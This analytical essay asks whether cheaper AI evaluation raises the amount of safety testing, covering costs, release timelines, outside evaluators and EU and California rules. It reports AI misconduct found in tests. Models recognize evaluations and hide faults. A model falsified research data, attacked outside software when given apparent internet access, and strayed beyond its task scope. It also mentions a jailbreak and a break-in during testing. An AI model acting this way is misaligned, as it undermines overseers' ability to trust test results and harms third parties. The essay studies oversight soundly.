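Evaluators could also get around the deadline by starting earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the external evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should not have to wait until just before release. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during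 training*). If our evaluator could start 30 days earlier under the same cap, it could run 160 tests instead of 40. It would have to repeat some of them because the model changes during training. Chan's problem would also remain, since the developer would decide when to let the evaluator in.

### Matching what rivals publish

Reputation could set the amount of testing even without a law or a deadline. Suppose customers and journalists can't judge how much testing a model needs, but can see what each company publishes. A developer that reports fewer tests than its rivals looks careless, while one that reports more gains little, because few readers can tell what the extra tests were worth. So a developer whose rivals each report 100 tests will also run 100, even if the price per test falls.

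Tsoy's market has no such target. Each firm loses money from its own accidents, and the amount of safety data it buys does not depend on what the other firms buy. A reputational target also requires a way to compare companies, which evaluators may not want to provide. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Such a target can also affect only what a company publishes, so it gives the company no reason to limit private checks that its engineers find useful, such as monitoring that catches bugs.

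The target may rise if tests become cheaper for everyone. Suppose each developer decides how many tests to run by giving 90 percent weight to the number its rivals published last time and 10 percent to the number it would choose for its own reasons. All start at 100 tests. Then the price of a test halves, and at an elasticity of 0.67 each developer's own preference rises to 159.

If only one developer gets the lower price, it moves to about 106 tests (90 percent of 100 plus 10 percent of 159) and stays near there, because its rivals have barely moved. If all developers get it, they all publish about 106 in the first round. That becomes the new standard, so they publish about 111 in the next round. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 159, the number they would have chosen without looking at each other. They reach about 138 after ten rounds and eventually approach 159.

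So imitation can delay the effect of a lower price without preventing it. A study of one developer that negotiated a discount would show almost no response, and so would a study of the whole industry over a single release. Because AI judges are available to every large developer, the industry-wide case is more relevant here.

How far the target rises depends on the 10 percent. If developers care only about matching each other, any common number of tests can persist indefinitely, whether it is 100 or 159. The target then moves when something disrupts it, such as a company deciding to advertise its thoroughness. Cheaper tests make that strategy less expensive, but they also make it easier for rivals to catch up, so a company that foresees this may not try it.

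### More releases with the same testing

Someone who holds the Jevons view can accept that each release gets a fixed number of tests and still expect the total to grow. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests on each of four releases a year, or 160 in total. If tests take half as long, the developer might halve the release window and bring out eight models a year. Each model still gets 40 tests, but the total is now 320.

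This reply works only if testing was holding up releases. A developer that spends $200,000 on tests for a model is unlikely to change its schedule if the bill falls to $100,000. Faster tests could change it if testing is the only step left before launch. Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), an average of one every three and a half months. At that pace, saving a week or two per launch might allow one extra launch every two to four years, if the next model is ready in time.

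A developer can run more tests in total without examining any one model more closely, and the chance that a serious fault goes undetected can even rise. Suppose each release gets 40 tests, and these miss a serious fault in one release out of ten. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 34 percent with four releases and about 57 percent with eight, even though the developer runs twice as many tests with eight.

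Smaller releases change the calculation. A developer that splits one large update into two may introduce half as many new faults in each. If each release then has only a 5 percent chance of an undetected fault, the yearly risk is again about 34 percent. It could be lower if results from one version apply to the next, because the developer could then focus the 40 tests on what has changed.

Cheaper computing could help or hurt oversight, because developers use it to build models as well as to check them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) finds that the effect of cheaper inputs on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with computing power. If performance improves faster, each new model may have abilities that 40 tests can't cover, even if 40 were enough for the previous model. The developer would then need more tests per release to keep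 the same level of scrutiny.

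## Has oversight become cheaper?

The Jevons argument starts from a fall in price. Jevons could cite steam engines that did the same work with a tenth of the coal. Oversight includes many kinds of checks, whose prices have not all moved in the same direction.

### Labels

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of judging which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. A model read about 830 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for) and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It did this twice, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time, because models can favor an answer for its position. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, this came to six cents. Google's human labeling service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, so having a person read the same material would have cost 67 cents, or eleven times as much. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the labelers and setting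 up the AI system.

The gap has widened since then. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of an AI label at less than a cent. Human labor costs about the same as before, but developers save money by switching to models and save more as the models get cheaper.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of human and AI labeling in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They asked crowd workers and GPT-5.2 the same two questions about German TikTok comments to find the ones hostile to immigrants. People labeled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. The model labeled 25,974 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Classifiers trained on the larger AI-labeled set did better than those trained on the human labels. But the team still relied on human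 labels for the 1,200 comments it used to evaluate the classifiers.

Labeling with the strongest models can cost about two-thirds as much as paying people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares prices for labeling the opinions expressed in a text. Three crowd workers cost 41 pence per example, or about 55 cents. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents. That is more than 300 times what Hakimi and colleagues paid for a label from GPT-5.2, partly because the estimate allows for 10,000 tokens per example. The price of an AI label therefore depends heavily on which model makes it and how much the model has to read and write.

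The quoted price of human labeling can also be misleading. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but 100 usable examples cost $93.33 because the researchers kept only some of the answers. Experts cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist, and some labeling tasks take several hours.

How much a model saves also depends on how much of the job it can do. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that a label from a locally run model costs 6.8 percent as much as a human label. But the models could replace only 27 to 85 percent of the human work, depending on the kind of problem they had to detect in the videos, so the total cost fell by 25 to 79 percent.

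AI labels also differ slightly from human ones. Lee and colleagues found that preference models trained on AI labels predicted less accurately which answer people would prefer. For helpful dialogue, they were right 67.8 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for models trained on human labels. The assistants trained with the two kinds of labels were still about equally good, so the cheaper AI labels seem to have been a fair substitute for training assistants.

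### Fixed questions and agents

The simplest evaluations use a fixed set of questions that the model answers once each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published costs for these and for more complicated tests. HELM, a large set of evaluations that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 for 30 models. According to Hugging Face, evaluators could have ranked the models in nearly the same order by using a small share of the questions and 100 to 200 times less computing power.

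*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), the study behind that figure, is somewhat more cautious. It reports nearly the same results with a tenth of the questions, while after a 400-fold cut the models still fall into the same small groups.

Agents are harder to test cheaply. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on nine models across nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average, but one task on a coding benchmark could cost from eight cents to $32.

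That range comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which also looked for a way to run fewer tasks. It kept only those that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails can't show which agent is better. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and kept the rankings mostly intact. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times. Agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with, and each task requires a long and expensive run.

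These savings preserve models' rankings, but a developer checking for danger usually needs to know whether its model can do something specific, such as break into a company's network. Ndzomga found that a reduced set of tasks predicted agents' actual scores much less reliably than their ranking. His filter also removes tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, and a dangerous new ability might first appear on those tasks. Actual scores are easier to predict on tests made of fixed questions. Hugging Face describes a method that estimates a model's score on a 14,000-question exam from 100 questions, with an error of about 2 percent.

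A more recent study, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better design could save more on agent evaluations. It found that a model's rank depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. If evaluators try only a few scaffolds, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from zero to one. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues project that pooling benchmarks could cut costs by up to 83 percent, though this estimate again applies to rankings.

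Agent evaluations become more expensive when runs are repeated to check reliability, since an agent that completes a task once may fail the next time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed consistently across eight runs. Repeating every run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Even if Ndzomga's method cut that by a factor of 3.5, the cost would be about $91,000, more than twice the original.

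### What an AI grader saves

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI evaluation meant to show how well an AI system could do research by itself. An agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Running the agent costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. A grader must then decide whether its work meets each of 8,316 criteria.

Starace and colleagues assume that an expert would take 12 hours to grade each paper at $100 an hour, or $24,000 for the full set. Their AI grader costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for the set, which makes grading about 18 times cheaper. The whole evaluation became only 3.4 times cheaper, falling from $32,000 to $9,320, because the other $8,000 in costs stayed the same. Hugging Face puts the total at about $9,500 per agent. Even a free grader would cut the $9,320 by only another 14 percent.

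The grader is less accurate than an expert. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 means agreeing with the experts on every criterion and random guessing scored 0.49. A more expensive model cost $830 per paper and scored 0.84, so paying more for the grader barely improved accuracy. Starace and colleagues advise running the evaluation several times because an agent's results on the same paper vary a lot. The price of three runs would be close to that of a single run with human grading.

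OpenAI also made a cheaper version, in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it to see whether it reproduces the results. It costs about $4,200, less than half the price of the full test. For OpenAI's model o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, so the cheaper version was a weak guide to the full test's results.

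### Old abilities and new ones

In the 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier explained how AI can become cheaper while testing it becomes more expensive. Once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of running a model at that level falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, though Cottier was unsure whether this would continue. Testing can still become more expensive because the newest models do better the longer they reason, so finding the most a model can do requires paying for very long runs. He thought thorough and timely tests of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

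A test might cost $900 when the first model passes it. A year later, a model with the same ability could take it for between $1 and $100. But by then developers have stronger models that pass the old test easily, so few still want to buy it. They need a harder test with longer runs.

The fall in price saves developers money on checks that don't need the newest model. A developer can use last year's model to label answers or read ordinary conversations if that model is good enough. But if a monitor must be nearly as capable as the agent it watches, the developer pays the newest model's price for monitoring too.

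Prices in 2026 fit Cottier's account fairly well. The Decoder reports that Anthropic charged twice as much per token for Claude Fable 5 as for the earlier Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per test task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its token prices by 75 percent. One exception is Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis found in November to be slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 percent cheaper per task. These are the prices customers pay. A developer testing its own model pays only for the computing power, so its costs may have moved differently.

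The material for a test can cost more than running it. The harder cybersecurity benchmark that Chris Canal described might need $1.5 million worth of unpublished software flaws. That is $150,000 per model, before the cost of running the test, if the benchmark stays useful for ten models, and $500,000 if models master it so quickly that it is useful for only three. Such rapid mastery is a real possibility. An executive at Cisco told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking" because so many models already score highly on existing tests.

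One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. The company would avoid the purchase, but its model would be searching for weaknesses in other people's systems. According to Axios, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during safety testing a week earlier.

### The price of assurance

A developer buys checks to gain assurance, meaning justified confidence about how its model behaves. Suppose it wants to be 95 percent sure that a certain fault appears in fewer than one answer in 1,000. If the fault appeared in exactly one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 answers would have about a 5 percent chance of not containing it. So the developer needs to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find the fault in none of them.

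This assumes that a check always reveals the fault when it should. If it reveals only half the faults, the developer needs twice as many checks. In general, the cost is

3*c*/(*pd*)

where *c* is the price of a check, *p* is the fault rate the developer wants to rule out, and *d* is the share of faults that a check reveals. Assurance becomes more expensive whenever *d* falls by a larger factor than *c*. In the table, a person used to check an earlier model's answers for a dollar each, and an AI now checks a newer model's answers for ten cents.

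| Check | Price per check | Share of faults revealed | Checks needed | Cost of the same assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, earlier model | $1.00 | 100% | 3,000 | $3,000 |
| AI, newer model | $0.10 | 100% | 3,000 | $300 |
| AI, newer model | $0.10 | 50% | 6,000 | $600 |
| AI, newer model | $0.10 | 10% | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| AI, newer model | $0.10 | 5% | 60,000 | $6,000 |

In the last row, the price per check has fallen tenfold, but the price of assurance has doubled. False alarms would raise the price of assurance further. If the AI wrongly flags 1 percent of the 60,000 answers it checks, and a person spends $10 worth of time on each false alarm, that adds $6,000.

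A drop to 5 percent would be extreme for a grader that merely makes mistakes, but it is more plausible if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If a model recognizes 95 percent of tests and hides the fault in all of them, a check reveals the fault only 5 percent of the time, whether a person or an AI does the checking. Nobody knows how close current models come to this, because a model can recognize a test and still behave as usual. Instead of buying more checks, a developer can raise *d* by replaying real conversations, which GPT-5.2 seldom recognized as tests when OpenAI tried this.

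The developer may not know *d* either. Suppose it assumes that its checks reveal every fault when they reveal only 5 percent. It stops after 3,000 clean checks, which cost $300, and believes that fewer than one answer in 1,000 has the fault. Those checks only rule out rates above about one in 50. The developer would record a tenfold saving on what it believes is the same amount of oversight.

Ruling out rare faults in agents is expensive even with perfect checks. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, ruling out a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would cost about $5,500, and ruling out one that occurs once in 100,000 would cost about $550,000. A developer whose agents can do serious damage might reasonably want the stricter standard, but that would be an increase in demand for oversight, not in its price.

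### Where the price fell

The Jevons argument starts from the premise that oversight has become cheaper, and ordinary labels fit that premise best. They are at least ten times cheaper than in 2022, and often a hundred times cheaper, with only a modest loss of quality where researchers have measured it. Fixed question sets and the grading of written work also fit the premise, as does monitoring everyday conversations if an older model can do it.

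AI graders and better task selection have lowered the cost of agent evaluations, but longer runs and the need to repeat them have raised it. The cost of reaching a given level of confidence in the results may well have risen. Expert judgment and tests of the newest dangerous abilities do not appear to have become cheaper.

A developer's spending on oversight can rise because oversight has become more expensive, if demand is inelastic. At an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold rise in the price of agent evaluations would lead a developer to run half as many and spend twice as much. Someone who saw only the budget might mistake this for a Jevons effect, even though oversight had become more expensive and the developer was buying less of it.

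## Is time or money the limit before a release?

When automation makes tests faster, a developer can run more tests before a launch or launch earlier. Most of the evidence on this choice concerns OpenAI, because its staff and outside testers have told reporters about their deadlines and the company has replied.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarizes in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) adds that testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months.

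The schedule was much tighter by the spring of 2024, when OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, fitted its evaluations of GPT-4o into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that some safety staff felt pressure to rush because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date in May. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

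The same team member said that OpenAI's team began rehearsing the tests a few weeks before the launch date and booked human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company short of money for testing would hardly have paid so much to save a few days. If the evaluators had charged half as much, OpenAI would presumably still have tested for a week.

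The team had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. So a bad result probably wouldn't have delayed the launch.

In February 2025, METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release. In April, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported the accounts of eight OpenAI staff and outside testers. They said they had been getting "just days" for evaluations that would once have taken months, and that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources. Sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester in its headline.

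Testers have an interest in asking for more time, and anonymous complaints are hard to check, but METR made a similar complaint under its own name. It had tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around them, so it expected that more effort would produce higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

### More tests or an earlier launch

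OpenAI answered the Financial Times by pointing to the efficiency of automated testing. The Decoder paraphrased Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, as saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This suggests that OpenAI used at least some of the saved time to launch sooner, although he gave no figures.

If "just days" means six, the time available for testing fell by a factor of about 30 between GPT-4 and o3, so OpenAI would have needed to test about 30 times as fast to complete as many tests on o3. At ten times the speed, it would have completed about a third as many, and at 100 times the speed, about three times as many.

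A 30-fold gain is plausible for tests that use fixed questions and an AI grader, but not for tests in which a biologist has to read a model's laboratory plans. So the mix of tests probably changed, whether or not the total did. The Financial Times found some sign of this. OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training in dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, to see how much help a determined user could get from them. These tests need custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models, and its safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. The company replied that no standard requires this kind of test and that it follows best practice.

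Either price or time could explain why OpenAI skipped the expensive test and kept the cheap ones. A buyer who cares about price would make the same choice, which fits the Jevons view. But the expensive test is also one of the slowest, so with a few days until launch, OpenAI might have skipped it even if it were free.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair to OpenAI, because GPT-4's testers probably had to invent methods that o3's testers could reuse. Testers can also start on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice because the model may still change. OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released.

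A log of each release would settle much of the disagreement if it recorded the day a testable model first existed, the launch date planned at that time, the start and finish of every test, and the actual launch date. If tests became ten times as fast, a developer that split the gain evenly between speed and more testing would run about three times as many tests in about a third of the time. A developer that used the whole gain for speed would run the same tests in a tenth of the time.

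The log should also list the tests that staff wanted but didn't run, with the reason for each. "No time" and "too expensive" have very different implications for elasticity, and we can't tell which was true from the number of completed tests. Developers' published reports on their models contain parts of such a log but rarely mention the tests that staff gave up.

### Automated tests and expert reviews

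Five days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a new version of its policy on severe risks. OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed evaluations that could scale too. It had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep up with "this faster cadence." Experts would still carry out "deep dives," partly to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

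In this account, OpenAI automates its tests because its releases have become more frequent. But automated testing could also allow more frequent releases, since a company that had to test every update by hand might release fewer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, shows how the two kinds of test were used together. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's code into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

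Experts then tested whether Astra could find and exploit new flaws in a real browser and operating system. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the public version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

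A cheaper expert would not have shortened those runs, because the model worked alone for most of that time. An automated grader might have accepted the first browser attack as a success.

Elsewhere, OpenAI has put at least part of the time saved by automation into more testing. Before the launch, it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra. An AI monitor flagged 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. A person reviewing Astra's tasks at one minute each would have needed more than five months, almost as long as the whole testing period for GPT-4. OpenAI could not have run this test by hand on any of its recent schedules.

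### Outside testers in 2026

Outsiders seem to have gained less. Some who complained to Axios in July 2026 about limited access said they were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get.

According to OpenAI's report on Astra, Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, including two with fast access to a version whose reasoning Apollo could read. In one test, Astra worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models, where it could falsify the data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause.

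Apollo clearly wasn't short of runs. Yet it concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had so little time and partly because Astra often recognized the tests. In 41 percent of samples at one high effort setting, and 51 percent at the maximum setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Running the same test another 30,000 times would not have made it harder to recognize. Apollo probably needed time to design more convincing situations.

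Britain's AI Security Institute also had limited time and could not finish testing whether Astra would evade monitoring while working as an agent. In a different test, it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. The institute couldn't tell whether Astra did this only because it suspected a simulation, and was still running experiments on that question when OpenAI published the report.

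Some tests also have to happen in order. In April, the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way of getting past its safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Time may not have been the obstacle in that case, but an evaluator can't check a fix until the developer has made it, and running more tests at once doesn't remove that wait.

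| Model | Release | Who tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outsiders | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week before release |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outsiders | "Just days" |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |

The table's figure for GPT-4 covers the whole testing period, while its figures for GPT-4.5 and Astra each cover one outside tester's access. OpenAI's staff could have tested Astra for much longer than three days. The table can't show whether Anthropic or Google gives testers more time.

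Many evaluators now want to work inside the companies, which would give them time with a model long before its launch. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on every leading developer to accept independent evaluators who control what they publish and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) renews Hobbhahn's case for earlier testing, citing the Hugging Face break-in, and asks that evaluators get the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it isn't neutral, but its point about timing seems right.

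OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If outside assessors eventually get that level of access, price could matter more to them, because they would no longer lose their access after a few days.

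*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a fixed legal waiting period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended.

Such a rule would prevent a developer from using faster tests to put a model into use earlier. The developer could still choose not to fill the extra days with more testing, but it would gain no time by doing so. The rule would also help to measure elasticity. If the waiting period stayed the same while the price of tests fell, a rise in the number of tests would be much easier to attribute to price than it is now, at least when comparing models of similar risk.

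### When OpenAI slowed a release

The strongest evidence against a fixed schedule is OpenAI's delay of Astra. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical," the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It expanded testing of its safeguards and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It released Astra two days later.

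That was 27 days after the first announcement, but the delay may have been shorter or longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported in August that the timing of the release was unclear, so there is no earlier date to compare with. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay.

The episode counts against a strict version of the opposing view, in which the launch date is fixed and testing has to fit around it. When OpenAI planned GPT-4o in 2024, it responded to an alarming result by launching an older version on schedule, but in 2026 it delayed the launch. The episode doesn't support the Jevons view much either, because OpenAI's demand for testing shifted in response to what Astra could do rather than to cheaper testing.

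The company also spent much of the time making the model safer rather than checking it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in one set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even with these extra weeks, Apollo got three days. OpenAI may have kept changing Astra until shortly before the launch, so that a nearly finished version would have existed only briefly. Delaying a release gives outsiders more time only if the developer stops changing the model early enough or lets them test unfinished versions.

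OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking features at first. The rest of the model went to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A staged release makes time less of a limit, since the developer can keep studying the riskiest features after it starts earning money from the others.

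OpenAI shelved its next Astra model at the end of September. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Within two months, the company had slowed one release and stopped another.

Cheap tests may have contributed less directly to the August decision. OpenAI based it on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, and announced it the day after making it. If those evaluations had taken months, the company might have learned about Astra's abilities too late to change its plans, or after its staff were already using the model widely. Faster tests can therefore lengthen the release window when they find something alarming early enough.

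## Do laws and written company policies fix the amount?

The main laws on advanced AI don't set a fixed amount of testing, like the 300 units of safety data the firm in the earlier example had to buy. This is evidence against the view that legal minimums determine how much developers test. Some of the duties in these laws set a standard that changes as testing methods improve, and others only require a developer to publish what it did. Company policies are mostly vague about amounts too.

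### Europe's duties

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must evaluate the model using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art," including attempts to provoke dangerous behavior. Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests, hours or outside testers this requires.

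The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta hasn't signed, so it has to persuade the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

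The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code about severe risks, requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Testers need enough time, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code comes closest to naming an amount when it gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. But this is only an example, so a developer can argue that a shorter period was enough.

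Outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access and time, unless one of two exemptions applies. A developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can also skip them if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. To show this, it needs scores on "light-weight benchmarks" no higher than the older model's, and no other reason to think the risk has grown. This seems reasonable for small updates, but it means that a cheap benchmark can replace an expensive outside evaluation instead of adding to it.

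Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, far fewer than the Code's 20 business days. OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, because the 20 days include designing the tests and analyzing the results, some of which Apollo could do without the model, and other evaluators may have had longer. But if a developer can treat three days as adequate, the Code doesn't determine how long outside evaluators get with a model.

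Enforcement may change this. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. The law firm WSGR notes that the AI Omnibus, which postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, did not change these powers. Soares reports that the AI safety team at the Commission's AI Office had 38 people in July. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues," in which officials could tell a developer that three days is too short. The example of 20 days might then work much like a rule.

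### When the minimum moves

The wording "state of the art" matters for the Jevons argument because it means a fall in price can raise the legal requirement. Suppose that, without any rule, a careful developer would buy 300 checks per model at $100 each and a less careful one would buy 100. If the price falls to $10 and both respond as in Tsoy's formula with β at 0.5, each would choose to buy 4.64 times as many checks. The table shows what the less careful developer does under different rules.

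| Rule | Checks at $100 | Checks at $10 | Spending at $100 | Spending at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 464 | $10,000 | $4,640 |
| At least 300 checks | 300 | 464 | $30,000 | $4,640 |
| As many as the careful developer | 300 | 1,392 | $30,000 | $13,920 |

As before, the fixed minimum stops mattering once the price has fallen about fivefold. The slowest rate Cottier gave for the fall in the cost of a given level of AI ability was ninefold a year. If the price of a check fell that fast, it would reach that point within about nine months. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it every two years or so, which would be too infrequent to keep a number up to date.

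The matching rule legally requires the less careful developer to match the careful developer's response to the price. Both buy more checks as the price falls, which supports the quantity condition. But the careful developer's elasticity is only 0.67, so the less careful developer spends less than half of what it did before, and the spending condition isn't supported.

The European Commission defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice." So a developer can't defend its tests by showing that most rivals do the same, and a university or government institute could raise the standard with a method that no company has adopted. This makes a legal standard less likely to stay at one level than a reputational one, which can stay at any level if developers only copy each other.

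The standard can also affect models already on sale. A developer must update its safety report to the AI Office if it has reason to think its argument that the model is safe no longer holds. The Code lists a major improvement in evaluation methods as a possible reason. If somebody found a cheap way to stop models from recognizing tests, developers might have to test their existing models again. They must in any case update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

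But "state of the art" describes how good the methods are, and a better method may need fewer checks. Under the Code, a method that achieves equal safety more efficiently also counts as an advance. If officials accepted a filter like Ndzomga's for agent benchmarks, a developer could comply with about half the runs. Cheaper methods therefore seem more likely to raise the requirement when they make a new kind of check practical, such as replaying a million conversations, than when they reduce the work in an existing check.

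A developer that invents a better test may raise the minimum amount of oversight it is later required to do. That gives it some reason not to publish the test, although publishing it would raise the minimum for its rivals too.

### Publishing what was done

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these companies must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

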